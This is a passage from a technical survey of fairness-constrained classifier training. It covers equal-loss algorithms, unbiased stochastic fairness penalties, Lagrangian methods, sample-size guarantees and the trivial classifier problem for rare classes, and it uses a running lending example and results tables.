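1. Train one model for group a alone and one for group b alone. Group a's losses under these two models are the ends of the search range.
2. Take the midpoint c of the range. Among all models that give group a a loss of at most c, find the one with the lowest loss for group b. This is a convex problem.
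3. If group b's loss is c or more, the cap on group a is too tight, so c becomes the new lower end. Otherwise c becomes the new upper end.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the range is narrow enough.

In the example, the range starts as [0, 1]. With c = 0.5, the best model has w = 0.71 and a loss of 0.17 for group b, so the range shrinks to [0, 0.5]. With c = 0.25, group b's loss is 0.5, so the range becomes [0.25, 0.5]. Two more steps narrow it to [0.31, 0.38], which contains the answer, 0.34.

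When both groups have the same loss, the overall loss is the same too, so the best equal-loss model is the one with the lowest common loss. Under the algorithm's conditions, minimising the worst-group objective gives the same model. That objective is convex for linear scores, so convex optimisation methods are enough to find this model.

The proof covers two groups and losses that are differentiable and strictly convex, each with a single minimum. It also assumes that a model trained for one group alone does not give that group the higher loss. This assumption fails if one group is much harder to predict than the other. If the tolerance is positive, the developer runs the algorithm twice, each time with a different group's loss higher by the tolerance, and keeps the model with the lower overall loss.

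A faster version trains an ordinary model and a model for the worse-off group alone, then searches along the straight line between their weights. The gap shrinks and the overall loss rises along this line, so bisection finds the first point where the gap is within the tolerance. That point may not be the optimum, but its overall loss is never higher than the worse-off group's loss under the ordinary model.

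To use either version with a neural network, Khalili and colleagues train the network normally, then freeze everything except the last layer. The output is linear in the last layer's weights, so each group's loss is convex in them. The equal-loss constraint is not convex, but both versions can handle it under the same conditions as for a linear model. ELminimizer then finds the best equal-loss last layer for the frozen features, but the resulting network is not necessarily the best one.

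They tested the method by predicting the first-year grades of US law students, with Black and White students as the groups and a tolerance of zero. The table shows the mean squared error on test data and the difference in this error between the groups, averaged over five random splits.

| Method | Linear: error | Linear: gap | Network: error | Network: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty that grows during training | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
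| Linear relaxation | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| FairBatch | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| ELminimizer | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| Faster version | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.09 |

FairBatch draws more training examples from whichever group has the higher loss. Its results varied widely between runs, and it failed badly on the Adult data. ELminimizer left the smallest gaps on the law school data, though with a standard deviation of about 0.05. Equal losses do not imply that the two groups receive equal decisions, and neither did classifier A's similar error rates.

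### Why small batches exaggerate the disparity

Developers usually train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent. Each step computes the gradient of the objective on a small random batch of examples, because using all the data would take too much time or memory. A single batch gives an inaccurate gradient, but for an ordinary loss the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible batches equals the gradient on the full data.

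Most disparity penalties do not have this property. Suppose a lender approves half of each group, and every batch contains one random applicant from each:

Gap on all the data: |0.5 − 0.5| = 0  
Average gap over batches: (0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5

The signed gap would average zero, because a batch that favours group a cancels one that favours group b. Taking the absolute value prevents this, and so does squaring. With m random applicants from each group, the average squared gap in a batch is

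true gap² + (variance in group a + variance in group b)/m.

If m is 32 and the lender approves half of each group, the extra term is 0.0156, which equals the square of a 12.5-point gap. The slope is biased too, because when the penalty uses smooth scores instead of decisions, the extra term contains the variance of those scores within each group. Training on small batches therefore pushes all the scores together, even if there is no gap to close.

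Larger batches reduce the bias, and some objectives avoid it. The covariance between group and score is an average over people, so a batch can estimate it without bias. A batch can also estimate the objective in α-β fair machine learning without bias, because that objective is a sum with one term per example.

### Rewriting the penalty as an average

Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, remove the bias from a nonlinear penalty. Their method, FERMI, measures how strongly the decision j depends on the group g:

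D = Σⱼ Σ_g P(j, g)²/(P(j)·P(g)) − 1.

This is zero exactly when demographic parity holds. With two groups and two decisions, it equals πₐπ_b × gap²/(r(1 − r)), where r is the overall approval rate. For classifier A it is 0.16 × 0.245²/(0.476 × 0.524), or 0.039. For equal opportunity, the formula is the same but is computed over repayers only.

P(j, g) and P(j) are both averages over people, but D divides one by the other, and the average of a ratio over batches is not the ratio of the averages. The solution is an identity that holds for any positive v:

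u²/v = max over w of (2wu − w²v).

To see why, write the expression in brackets as u²/v − v(w − u/v)². The second part is never negative, and it vanishes at w = u/v. Applying the identity to each pair of a decision and a group, with u = P(j, g)/√P(g) and v = P(j), turns the training problem into

min over θ, max over w: R̂(θ) + λ·[Σⱼ Σ_g (2wⱼ_g·P(j, g)/√P(g) − wⱼ_g²·P(j)) − 1],

where θ stands for the network's weights. The group shares P(g) do not depend on the model, so the developer can calculate them once. For fixed w, everything else is an average over people, and even a batch of one example gives an unbiased slope. Each training step moves θ downhill and w uphill.

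Lowy and colleagues make the objective differentiable by using the network's probability of approval in place of the final decision. FERMI therefore limits differences in average probabilities between groups. As with the other smooth surrogates, approval rates could still differ between groups if a lender approves everyone above 50%.

Baharlouei, Patel and Razaviyayn (2023), in *f-FERM*, extend the idea to a family of measures called f-divergences. Write p for P(j, g) and q for P(j)·P(g), which are equal under demographic parity. An f-divergence is the sum of q·f(p/q) over all pairs, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The choice f(t) = (t − 1)² gives FERMI's measure, and t·log t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A convex function is the maximum of its tangent lines, so

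q·f(p/q) = max over A of (A·p − f*(A)·q),

where f*, the convex conjugate of f, supplies the tangent lines' intercepts. Once again p and q appear only as averages.

Using logistic regression on Adult, Lowy and colleagues compared FERMI with three other penalty methods and with a naive baseline that randomly replaces some of the model's predictions with the majority label. With batches of one example, none of the three other methods beat the baseline. FERMI did almost as well with batches of four as with the full data. For a neural network that detects toxic comments, with the comments grouped by the religion they mention, FERMI and the earlier method MinDiff were close at a batch size of 128, but FERMI had the better trade-off at 16.

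When the researchers deleted 90% of the gender labels at random, FERMI's trade-off between accuracy and fairness was only slightly worse than with complete data. This result may not hold if people who withhold their gender differ from those who state it.

Baharlouei and colleagues found a similar pattern on the Adult dataset with four groups defined by gender and race. Their method performed consistently with the full data and with batches of 64, 8 and 2, while the competing methods did worse as batches shrank. No divergence was best in every experiment, so they suggest choosing one by cross-validation.

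### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Lowy and colleagues prove that FERMI converges with any batch size. They assume that the loss and the network's probabilities vary smoothly with the weights, that every group has members, and that the average probability of each decision stays above a fixed positive number during training. Under these assumptions, the algorithm finds weights at which the expected size of the objective's gradient is at most δ, using on the order of 1/δ⁵ gradient evaluations. The general theorem for f-FERM gives a bound on the order of 1/δ⁸. Halving δ therefore multiplies the bound by 32 for FERMI and by 256 for f-FERM. Neither theorem covers ReLU networks, because ReLU is not smooth at zero.

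An approximate stationary point is a set of weights where the slope is close to zero, and it can be much worse than the best classifier. A network with the smooth activation tanh could have all its weights at zero, apart from a constant added at the end. In the lending example, if that constant matches the overall repayment rate of 46%, every applicant gets the same score and the lender refuses everyone. The logistic loss and FERMI's penalty both have zero slope at these weights, so they are a stationary point for any λ. Training from random weights is unlikely to stop exactly there, but the theorem does not rule it out.

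No stronger guarantee is available in general. Lowy and colleagues note that even finding a local minimum of a non-convex objective can be computationally intractable. They extend their result from the training data to the whole population, provided that the algorithm uses each example only once and the sample is large enough, though the theorem gives no explicit sample size.

### Raising λ while the constraint is violated

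FERMI needs a fixed λ, which the developer has to find by trial and error. Multiplier methods instead start from a tolerance ε and adjust λ during training:

```
start with λ = 0
repeat:
    draw a batch
    θ ← θ − η₁ × slope of [loss + λ × surrogate gap]
    λ ← max(0, λ + η₂ × (gap − ε))
```

The step sizes η₁ and η₂ control how fast the weights and λ change. With η₂ = 2, a gap of 15 points and a tolerance of 5 points, λ rises by 0.2 in one update. To limit the gap in both directions, the developer uses two signed constraints, each with its own λ. This also avoids the bias caused by taking the absolute value of the gap in each batch.

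If no λ selects a suitable model, training can oscillate. For example, if the only choices are classifiers A and B, with gaps of 15 and 3 points, and the tolerance is 10 points, λ rises until it passes 0.075. B then replaces A as the minimiser of the objective, and λ falls again. The final model depends on when training stops. Over many rounds, the method selects A about 58% of the time, which keeps the average gap at 10 points.

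Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, use the surrogate only to update θ, because only that update needs a slope. They update λ using the size of the real violation, which the algorithm can count from actual decisions. If both updates used the surrogate, training would satisfy the surrogate constraint, which may be stricter or looser than the real one.

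Their full method, the proxy-Lagrangian, gives one weight, λ₀, to the loss and one to each of the m constraints. The weights always sum to 1:

```
M ← an (m+1) × (m+1) matrix with every entry 1/(m+1)
repeat T times:
    λ ← the solution of Mλ = λ whose entries sum to 1
    draw a batch
    save θ and λ₀
    v ← (0, true violation 1, …, true violation m)
    θ ← θ − η₁ × slope of [λ₀ × loss + Σ λₖ × surrogate violation k]
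    multiply each entry Mᵢⱼ by exp(η₂ × vᵢ × λⱼ)
    rescale each column of M to sum to 1
```

Large violations shift weight from the loss to the constraints. The proof requires that the weights perform well on average and that no fixed swap, such as moving all the weight from constraint 1 to constraint 2, would do much better. The matrix is needed for the second requirement.

The final classifier is a random mixture of the saved models, each with probability proportional to its λ₀. If the surrogates are never below the true violations, the mixture nearly satisfies the true constraints on average. Its loss is close to or below that of the best single model that satisfies the surrogate constraints. As with repeated weighted training, a linear program can reduce the mixture to a few models.

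For a neural network, this guarantee assumes that training comes close to the global minimum in every round. Stochastic gradient descent, the method used in practice, is not assured to do this, so the guarantee no longer applies. For convex losses and surrogates, gradient descent is enough, even though the true constraints are not convex.

Cotter and colleagues tested a small network on COMPAS, where a positive prediction is that the defendant will reoffend. They required the true positive rates for black, white, male and female defendants to each be at most 5 points above the overall rate. The last column of the table shows how many points the worst group was above this limit on test data.

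| Training | Classifier used | Error | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | Single model | 31.1% | 10.8 |
| Surrogate in both updates | Last model | 32.3% | 10.0 |
| Surrogate in both updates | Small mixture | 36.8% | 2.8 |
| Proxy-Lagrangian | Last model | 31.6% | 4.8 |
| Proxy-Lagrangian | Small mixture | 31.7% | 1.1 |
| True counts, simple λ update | Small mixture | 31.5% | 1.5 |
| True counts, simple λ update | Best single model | 31.0% | −0.9 |

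Using true counts to update λ made a large difference. With surrogates in both updates, the last model was barely fairer than the unconstrained one, and the mixture was much less accurate. The matrix update was not clearly better than the simple one, which has no guarantee. Its best single model, chosen on the training data, was the only classifier in the table to meet the limit on test data. The test set had 1,225 people, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

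### A benchmark on census data

Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, compared several more recent algorithms. The task was to predict whether people in Oklahoma earn more than $50,000, using 17,917 census records with white and non-white people as the groups. The network had two hidden layers. They tested four ways of limiting the difference between the groups' average losses:

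- The augmented Lagrangian method adds a penalty on the squared violation to the usual multiplier term.
- A smoothed version also keeps the weights close to a running average of their earlier values.
- The switching subgradient method takes a step to reduce the violation whenever it is too large, and otherwise takes a step to reduce the loss.
- Stochastic Ghost solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find a direction that reduces the loss and respects the constraints.

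The comparison also included fairret, a library of differentiable fairness penalties by Buyl and colleagues, set to reduce the accuracy difference between groups. The table shows average test results over ten runs. The disparity columns show how far the groups' rates are from their mean, multiplied by 100. For equalized odds, the disparity is averaged over true and false positive rates.

| Method | Error | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
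|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 20.9% | 9.8 | 15.5 |
| fairret penalty | 21.1% | 9.1 | 14.1 |
| Switching subgradient | 21.2% | 10.3 | 16.8 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 22.3% | 8.3 | 10.8 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 23.9% | 8.6 | 12.3 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 24.4% | 5.8 | 11.4 |

Kliachkin and colleagues consider the two augmented Lagrangian methods the best compromise, but the smoothed version removed less than a third of the disparity on either measure and made 1.4 more mistakes per 100 people. The switching method stayed closest to the limit on the loss difference, but the disparities in its decisions were no smaller than those of the unconstrained network. Developers who care about approval rates should therefore constrain those rates directly instead of constraining losses.

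In a second test, on Virginia data with five groups defined by marital status, an ordinary penalty performed about as well as the constrained methods. However, finding a good λ took preliminary runs, and the results were sensitive to its value. The smoothed augmented Lagrangian was less sensitive to its settings.

None of these algorithms has a convergence proof that covers the problem it was used to solve. The proof for the smoothed method, for instance, assumes linear constraints. Kliachkin and colleagues knew of no algorithm with a guarantee for the combination of random batches, inequality constraints, and losses that are non-convex and non-smooth, as in a ReLU network. This is consistent with the theorems for FERMI and f-FERM, which concern smooth penalties with a fixed λ.

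### Building the constraint into the network

A penalty or multiplier only encourages the network to satisfy the constraint. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* enforces it with an extra final layer, which replaces a batch's scores with the closest set of scores that meets the limit:

minimise Σ(pᵢ − zᵢ)² subject to |avgₐ p − avg_b p| ≤ ε,

where zᵢ are the network's original scores and pᵢ the new ones.

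With two groups and one constraint, the layer shifts each group's scores by its own constant whenever the gap in average scores exceeds ε, lowering the higher-scoring group and raising the other. Suppose a batch contains eight applicants from group a with an average score of 1 and two from group b with an average of 0. At ε = 0, the layer subtracts 0.2 from each score in group a and adds 0.8 to each score in group b, so both averages become 0.8. In effect, the lender applies a separate threshold to each group. It must know every applicant's group when it makes a prediction, and an applicant's score depends on who else is in the batch.

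During training, when the constraint is active, the layer also removes the part of the gradient that would change the gap. The network therefore learns to make good predictions after the adjustment. Training normally and adjusting the scores afterwards does not have this benefit.

Forcing the averages to match in small batches would distort the scores too much, so for these batches a penalty replaces the strict limit. The penalty's weight, λ, rises after a batch with too large a gap and falls after one with a small gap. In the long run, the average gap per batch, weighted by batch size, is provably at most ε.

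The guarantee applies to average scores, not decisions, so it has the same weakness as the linear surrogate. The layer would not change the scores of the eight applicants, whose average scores were already equal, so their 50-point gap in approval rates would remain. The layer is also of limited use for equal opportunity, which can't be enforced on new applicants without knowing who will repay.

The researchers tested five types of network on detecting smiles in CelebA images and predicting whether people in FairFace images are over 30. The table shows the accuracy of the best-performing type.

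| Method | CelebA | FairFace |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness layer | 91.8% | 80.8% |
| Adjustment after training | 88.8% | 76.5% |
| Penalty | 50.1% | 55.1% |

Across all five types, the layer was 0.3 to 4.3 points more accurate than adjustment after training. The penalty's poor results are weak evidence about penalties in general, because the limits on average scores were extremely tight, at 0.001 for CelebA and 0.0001 for FairFace, and the researchers chose λ mainly to meet them. On 32 synthetic regression problems, the layer had the lowest test loss in 22 to 27 cases, depending on the batch sizes. With large batches, it did worse than other methods on six to eight problems where predictions also had to stay within a narrow range, possibly because training got stuck in a local minimum.

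## What a finite sample can guarantee

The methods described so far control the disparity on the training data, but a lender needs low disparity among future applicants. The two disparities can differ by many points when a group has few relevant examples.

### The margin of error of a measured gap

Suppose a lender tests a finished classifier on applicants whose records played no part in training. If a group's true positive rate is p and the test data include n of its repayers, the measured rate has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate of 80%:

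| Repayers tested | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 50 | 11.1 points |
| 400 | 3.9 points |
| 1,540 | 2.0 points |

The total number of applicants does not appear in the formula, so a test set of 100,000 people with only 50 repayers from group b still gives a margin of 11 points for that group.

The gap between two groups is less certain than either rate, because the variances add up:

margin of the gap = 1.96 × √(pₐ(1 − pₐ)/nₐ + p_b(1 − p_b)/n_b).

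If the figures for classifier A came from test data, its equal opportunity gap would be 15 points, give or take 12. The 60 repayers in group b account for 92% of the variance in that estimate. Doubling the number of repayers tested from group b would lower the margin from 12.1 to 8.9 points, while doubling the number from group a would lower it only to 11.9. Classifier B has a measured gap of 3 points and a margin of 11, so the lender could not tell whether its true gap is within a limit of 5 points. If both groups have true positive rates of 80%, measuring the gap to within 5 points takes about 490 repayers from each.

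These margins hold only if the lender chose the classifier before looking at the data. Training uses the data to search many models for one that looks good on the sample. If 1,000 classifiers all had classifier A's rates in the population but made unrelated mistakes, about seven would show a gap below 1 point by luck on a sample of this size, and training with a strict limit would pick one of those seven.

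### A bound for every model at once

The standard remedy is to bound the estimation error for all models in the family at once. Let U(n) be a number such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no model's average loss on n random examples differs from its true risk by more than U(n). For linear models with bounded weights and the usual losses, U(n) shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

Donini and colleagues use this margin to prove that the constrained problem works with enough data. Let R and D be the risk and the disparity in the whole population, and let f* be the model with the lowest risk among those with D ≤ ε. Write S = U(n⁺ₐ) + U(n⁺_b), where n⁺ₐ and n⁺_b are the numbers of positives in the two groups. The developer trains with the wider tolerance ε + S and gets a model f̂. With probability at least 1 − 6δ,

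R(f̂) ≤ R(f*) + 2U(n)
D(f̂) ≤ ε + 2S.

The proof takes four steps:

1. The average loss on each group's positives is off by at most U(n⁺_g), so every model's disparity on the sample is within S of its true disparity.
2. The true disparity of f* is at most ε, so its sample disparity is at most ε + S and it satisfies the wider limit. Since f̂ has the lowest sample risk of all models within that limit, its sample risk is no higher than that of f*.
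3. Going from the sample to the population changes the risk of each of these two models by at most U(n). The true risk of f̂ is therefore at most 2U(n) above that of f*.
4. The sample disparity of f̂ is at most ε + S, so its true disparity is at most ε + 2S.

The bound on risk depends on the size of the whole sample, but the bound on disparity depends only on the number of positives (here, repayers) in each group. If the smaller group has few repayers, adding defaulters or more repayers from the larger group does little to tighten the disparity bound. For equalized odds, the disparity bound depends on the number of examples in each of the four combinations of group and label.

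To put numbers on this, take a family of N classifiers and the 0–1 loss. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, gives

U(n) = √(ln(2N/δ)/(2n)).

A million classifiers is a small family, since a linear model with six weights, each limited to ten values, has that many. If δ is 0.05/6, so that the theorem holds with 95% probability, U is 0.10 for all 1,000 applicants, 0.16 for the 400 repayers in group a and 0.40 for the 60 in group b. The error rate is then at most 20 points above the best possible one. The disparity is at most 111 points above ε, which guarantees nothing because a disparity can't exceed 100 points. To lower that bound to 5 points above ε, the lender would need about 62,000 repayers from each group, compared with 490 for measuring one finished classifier.

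The number of models explains only part of this difference. With a single classifier, the formula would still require 17,500 repayers from each group. The formula assumes that every rate could be near 50%, where sampling error is largest, and it adds the two groups' worst errors even though they rarely occur together. The theorem also includes the sampling error twice, once in the wider tolerance and once in the step to new applicants. It is useful in practice for showing which sample counts matter and how fast the error shrinks.

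Developers rarely widen the tolerance, and Donini and colleagues mostly set it to zero. Without the widening, the bound on disparity improves to ε + S, but the best fair model f* may violate the limit on the sample, so the comparison with it no longer holds. The theorem also assumes that training solves the problem exactly with the chosen loss, and replacing the 0–1 loss with a surrogate adds another error.

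### The same result for repeated weighted training

Agarwal and colleagues prove a similar theorem for the random mixtures that their algorithm produces. The developer again widens each limit, this time by

C′ × (the sum of 1/√nⱼ over the rates that the limit compares),

where nⱼ is the number of examples behind rate j. For demographic parity in group b, these are the 200 members of the group and all 1,000 applicants. With high probability, the mixture then satisfies

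error ≤ lowest possible error + 2ν + a term of order 1/√n
violation of each limit ≤ (1 + 2ν)/B + a term of order Σ 1/√nⱼ,

ignoring logarithms. As before, ν is the accuracy at which the algorithm stops and B the cap on the fairness penalties. More computing can make the parts with ν and B as small as the lender likes, but only more data can reduce the rest. If the developer makes both parts shrink at the same rate, the number of rounds in the theorem grows with the square of the sample size.

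The constants in this theorem are also large. C′ must be at least 2C + 2 + √(ln(4/δ)/2), where C reflects how well the family of classifiers can fit random labels. Even if C were zero, C′ would be at least 3.7 at δ = 0.01. In the lending data, the limit on group b would have to widen by at least 38 points for demographic parity and at least 66 points for the true positive rate under equalized odds. The tolerances in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments were at most 10 points. Zhang and colleagues give generalisation bounds for their extension of the method to more than two classes.

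### PAC-Bayesian bounds

PAC-Bayesian theory replaces the size of the family with a measure of how much the data have changed the model. Before seeing the data, the developer chooses a probability distribution over classifiers, called the prior. Training turns the prior into a second distribution, the posterior, and the resulting classifier draws a new model from it for each applicant. If training changes the distribution only slightly, there is little room to overfit the sample.

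Oneto, Donini and Pontil had derived a bound of this kind for equal opportunity in 2019. In its general form, the true gap exceeds the measured one by at most

√((K + ln(4√nₐ/δ))/(2nₐ)) + √((K + ln(4√n_b/δ))/(2n_b)),

where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between posterior and prior, a measure of how far apart they are. For demographic parity with 800 and 200 applicants and δ = 0.05, this comes to 22 points if K is 1 and 31 points if K is 10.

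*PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) starts from a tighter inequality, which gives the highest and lowest true rates compatible with each group's data. The bound on the gap is the largest difference between one group's highest rate and the other's lowest. The improvement is greatest for rates near 0 or 100%. For example, if a measured rate of 50% could mean a true rate of up to 60%, then at the same divergence and sample size a measured rate of zero means a true rate of at most 2%.

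A bound for a randomly drawn classifier can conceal serious disparities. Suppose the posterior gives equal weight to two models, one that approves all of group a and none of group b, and one that does the reverse. On average both groups have an approval rate of 50%, yet every decision comes from a model with a gap of 100 points. Bastian and colleagues therefore also prove a bound for deterministic classifiers that take a weighted vote among simple rules. Let g be the random classifier's error rate, u its error rate on the cases that the vote gets right, and v its error rate on the cases that the vote gets wrong. Then the error rate of the vote is

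(g − u)/(v − u).

For example, it is 0.20 when g = 0.25, u = 0.15 and v = 0.65. The weights of the rules set limits on u and v, and these limits turn a bound for the random classifier into a bound for the vote. The same reasoning applies to approval rates.

The algorithm trains a classifier by minimising (1 − λ) times the bound on error plus λ times the bound on disparity, so the developer gets a guarantee along with the model. Most earlier fairness bounds apply only after training.

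In the experiments, each rule compares one feature with a threshold. The table shows demographic parity results for the deterministic votes with gender as the group, averaged over five runs. MEPS is a US survey of medical spending, and the task is to predict who has fewer than ten medical visits.

| Dataset | People | Gap: guaranteed | Gap: test | Error: guaranteed | Error: test | Error of trivial classifier |
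|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 21.5% | 20.3% | 24% |
| COMPAS | 5,278 | 24.2 | 14.9 | 40.3% | 36.3% | 47% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 37.0% | 29.4% | 30% |
| MEPS | 15,839 | 39.8 | 4.5 | 21.9% | 15.1% | 18% |

On Adult, the guarantee is close to the test result and strong enough to be useful. On MEPS, it is almost nine times the measured gap. Bastian and colleagues attribute this to the number of features, which makes it harder to find weights that give good limits on u and v. The bound for German credit is surprisingly good for a sample of 1,000 people, but the classifier is hardly more accurate than one that approves everyone. If it approves nearly everyone, its approval rates lie in the range where the inequality is tightest.

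The random classifiers often achieved low disparity by being too inaccurate to use. On Adult, the one with the best guarantee for gender had a test gap of 0.9 points and an error rate of 43%. On COMPAS the error rate was 49%. The researchers selected models by their fairness bound alone, which favours classifiers that are close to random guessing. According to the paper's text, the new bound for random classifiers is at least as tight as the 2019 one, but in the results table it is looser every time, possibly because two rows are swapped. The theory so far covers two classes and two groups.

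### Choosing only the cutoffs on new data

A lender can get a much stronger guarantee by using the data behind it to make fewer choices. *FaiREE* (Li, Zou and Zhang, 2022) keeps the trained model's scores fixed and uses separate data to choose one cutoff for each group. The guarantee is distribution-free, meaning it holds for any distribution of scores, provided the applicants in each cell are drawn independently from the population the lender will serve.

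The method relies on a fact about ranked data. Suppose the lender sorts the scores of group b's 60 repayers and puts the cutoff at the 18th lowest, which refuses 18 of them and approves 42. If the scores have no ties, the share of all group b's repayers at or below that cutoff follows a beta distribution with parameters 18 and 43, whatever the scores look like. With 95% probability this share is between about 19% and 41%. The algorithm uses this fact as follows:

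1. For a pair of cutoffs, one from each group's sorted list, calculate the probability that the true gap exceeds the tolerance ε. It depends only on the two ranks and the two numbers of repayers.
2. Keep the pairs for which this probability is at most δ.
3. Among these, choose the pair with the lowest estimated error.

Li and colleagues shorten the search by considering only pairs that fit the form of the Bayes-optimal fair classifier. Step 3 selects from M pairs, so δ must be the acceptable failure probability divided by M.

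At least one pair qualifies if each group has at least

ln(δ/2)/ln(1 − ε)

repayers, rounded up. With δ = 0.05, that is 72 repayers for a tolerance of 5 points and 183 for 2 points. If the search covers 100 pairs and the lender accepts a 5% chance of failure overall, a 5-point tolerance takes 162. For equalized odds, δ/4 replaces δ/2 and the condition applies to every cell. Demographic parity needs only enough members of each group, with or without a loan history that ended well.

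These minimums are less useful than they look, because the pair of cutoffs that is certain to qualify is at the top of the lists, where the lender refuses almost everyone. Cutoffs that approve 80% of repayers again require about 490 per group for a 5-point tolerance.

Li and colleagues compared FaiREE with FairBayes, which uses the theory of the best fair classifier to set a separate cutoff for each group but doesn't allow for sampling error. They used simulated data with 1,000 examples and the Adult data, grouped by gender. The table gives the equal opportunity gap that 95% of repetitions stayed below.

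| Data and method | Limit | Gap, 95th percentile | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, FairBayes | 8 | 26.5 | 66.3% |
| Simulated, FaiREE | 8 | 7.3 | 62.1% |
| Adult, FairBayes | 7 | 14.0 | 84.7% |
| Adult, FaiREE | 7 | 6.5 | 84.5% |

FaiREE met its guarantee on both datasets, and on Adult it lost almost no accuracy. Equalized odds was much harder to satisfy. With a limit of 7 points, FaiREE's accuracy on Adult fell to 51%, but with a limit of 10 points it was 84.5%.

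FaiREE requires each applicant's group as an input. Hou and Zhang extend this type of guarantee to group-blind classifiers. They require that the true disparity be at most the tolerance with probability at least 1 − δ, and point out that solving the constrained problem on a sample does not ensure this. Most earlier methods guarantee only that any disparity above the tolerance disappears as the sample grows. With two groups, their procedure adjusts a single number after training and works with any existing model. They prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method with the same fairness guarantee can have a lower worst-case excess error.

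### Large networks that fit their training data

Bounds for a whole family are of little use for large neural networks. Such a network can often fit any labels in its training set, even random ones. Some setting of its weights then classifies every training example correctly but does no better than chance on new applicants, so U(n) cannot be much below one half.

A perfect fit also reduces some fairness terms to zero on the training data. If a network classifies all 1,000 lending records correctly, its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups. The equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps are therefore zero, even if the network will treat new applicants from the two groups very differently. A demographic parity term still penalizes the perfect fit, because repayment rates in the records differ by 20 percentage points between the groups.

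Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, looked for this effect in two applications. The first network detects five conditions, such as an enlarged heart, in chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. They measured its performance by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a given condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The table shows the difference in AUC between men and women, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the five conditions.

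| Fairness term | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Equal losses | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Equalized odds | 0.2 | 0.7 | 8.7 |
| Ratio of positive predictions | 0.4 | 1.1 | 7.6 |
| Equal losses, on held-out data | 0.4 | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| Equalized odds, on held-out data | 0.3 | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| Ratio of positive predictions, on held-out data | 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.4 |
| Loss of the worst-off group | 5.2 | 0.8 | 4.9 |

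Without a fairness term, the network's average AUC was about 95 on the training data for both sexes and 75 on the validation data, so it had overfitted heavily. The gap between the sexes on the training data was already almost zero. With the equalized odds penalty, the gap on the test data was nearly twice as large as without it. Enforcing the constraint on held-out data did not help either. Cherepanova and colleagues explain that a large network can overfit the constraint on that data as well.

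The evidence that penalties make matters worse is weak. The test set has only 234 images, so for a rare condition the AUC for one sex may depend on a handful of patients. On the validation set of about 44,700 images, the gap was between 0.5 and 1.1 points under every method. The penalties made little difference there, but there was also little disparity to remove. Equal true and false positive rates at one threshold also do not imply equal AUCs, so some of the penalties targeted a different quantity from the one in the table.

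Only the penalty for unequal losses narrowed the test gap between men and women, but it also widened the differences between age groups. Cherepanova and colleagues consider this a particular danger with flexible networks, whose decision boundaries can shift to reduce the gap between some groups while widening it between others.

The second application was face recognition on CelebA, where ordinary training gave lower test accuracy for women even though they made up 56% of the people in the data. A penalty on the difference in losses narrowed the gap on the training images but greatly reduced accuracy there. On validation and test images, the gap changed little. Part of this failure may be specific to the design of face recognition systems, which discard their final classification layer after training and use the remaining features to compare two photos. The penalty could have equalised the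 training losses mostly through that final layer.

A later reply, *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023), notes that the attempt with held-out data had fine-tuned the entire network. It proposes fine-tuning only the last layer, as Khalili and colleagues also do to equalise losses. The part being trained is then a linear model on fixed features. If the network has not already been trained on the data used for this step, the bounds for linear models apply again, and there are far fewer weights that could overfit.

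Choosing only the cutoffs takes this further, and FaiREE's guarantee holds for a network of any size. Both remedies use data that could have gone into training. If the lender set aside half of the 1,000 records, the adjustment would have about 30 repayers from group b, fewer than half of the 72 that FaiREE needs for a 5-point tolerance.

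## When one class is rare

In the lending example, 46% of applicants repay, so refusing everyone is wrong for nearly half of them. Fraud, serious illness and default are much rarer. If 2% of card payments are fraudulent, a classifier that flags none of them is right 98% of the time. It also satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds exactly.

### Why the trivial classifier wins

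A classifier that flags nobody meets even the strictest fairness tolerance, because all its rates are zero in every group. A penalty does not help either, because this classifier's objective equals the share of positives at any λ.

Suppose 67 of 1,000 borrowers will fall seriously behind on their payments. A model flags 30 people, and 18 of them are among the 67. It makes 61 mistakes (12 false alarms and 49 missed borrowers), only six fewer than a classifier that flags nobody. If the model's true positive rates differ by 12 points between groups, its objective is 0.061 + 0.12λ. Flagging nobody leaves no gap between groups, so its objective is 0.067, which is lower than the model's once λ is above 0.05. In the earlier example, classifier A beats refusing everyone until λ reaches 1.9.

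A better solver would not change this, because the loss treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. If no borrower has more than a 50% chance of falling behind, flagging nobody is the most accurate rule. It also has no disparity, so it is the Bayes-optimal fair classifier at every tolerance.

A developer can rule out the trivial classifier, which always predicts the negative class, by requiring a minimum true positive rate in each group, such as 35%. This constraint is linear in the classifier's decisions, so repeated weighted training can enforce it. More commonly, developers give false negatives more weight in the loss.

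### A credit study with 150,000 borrowers

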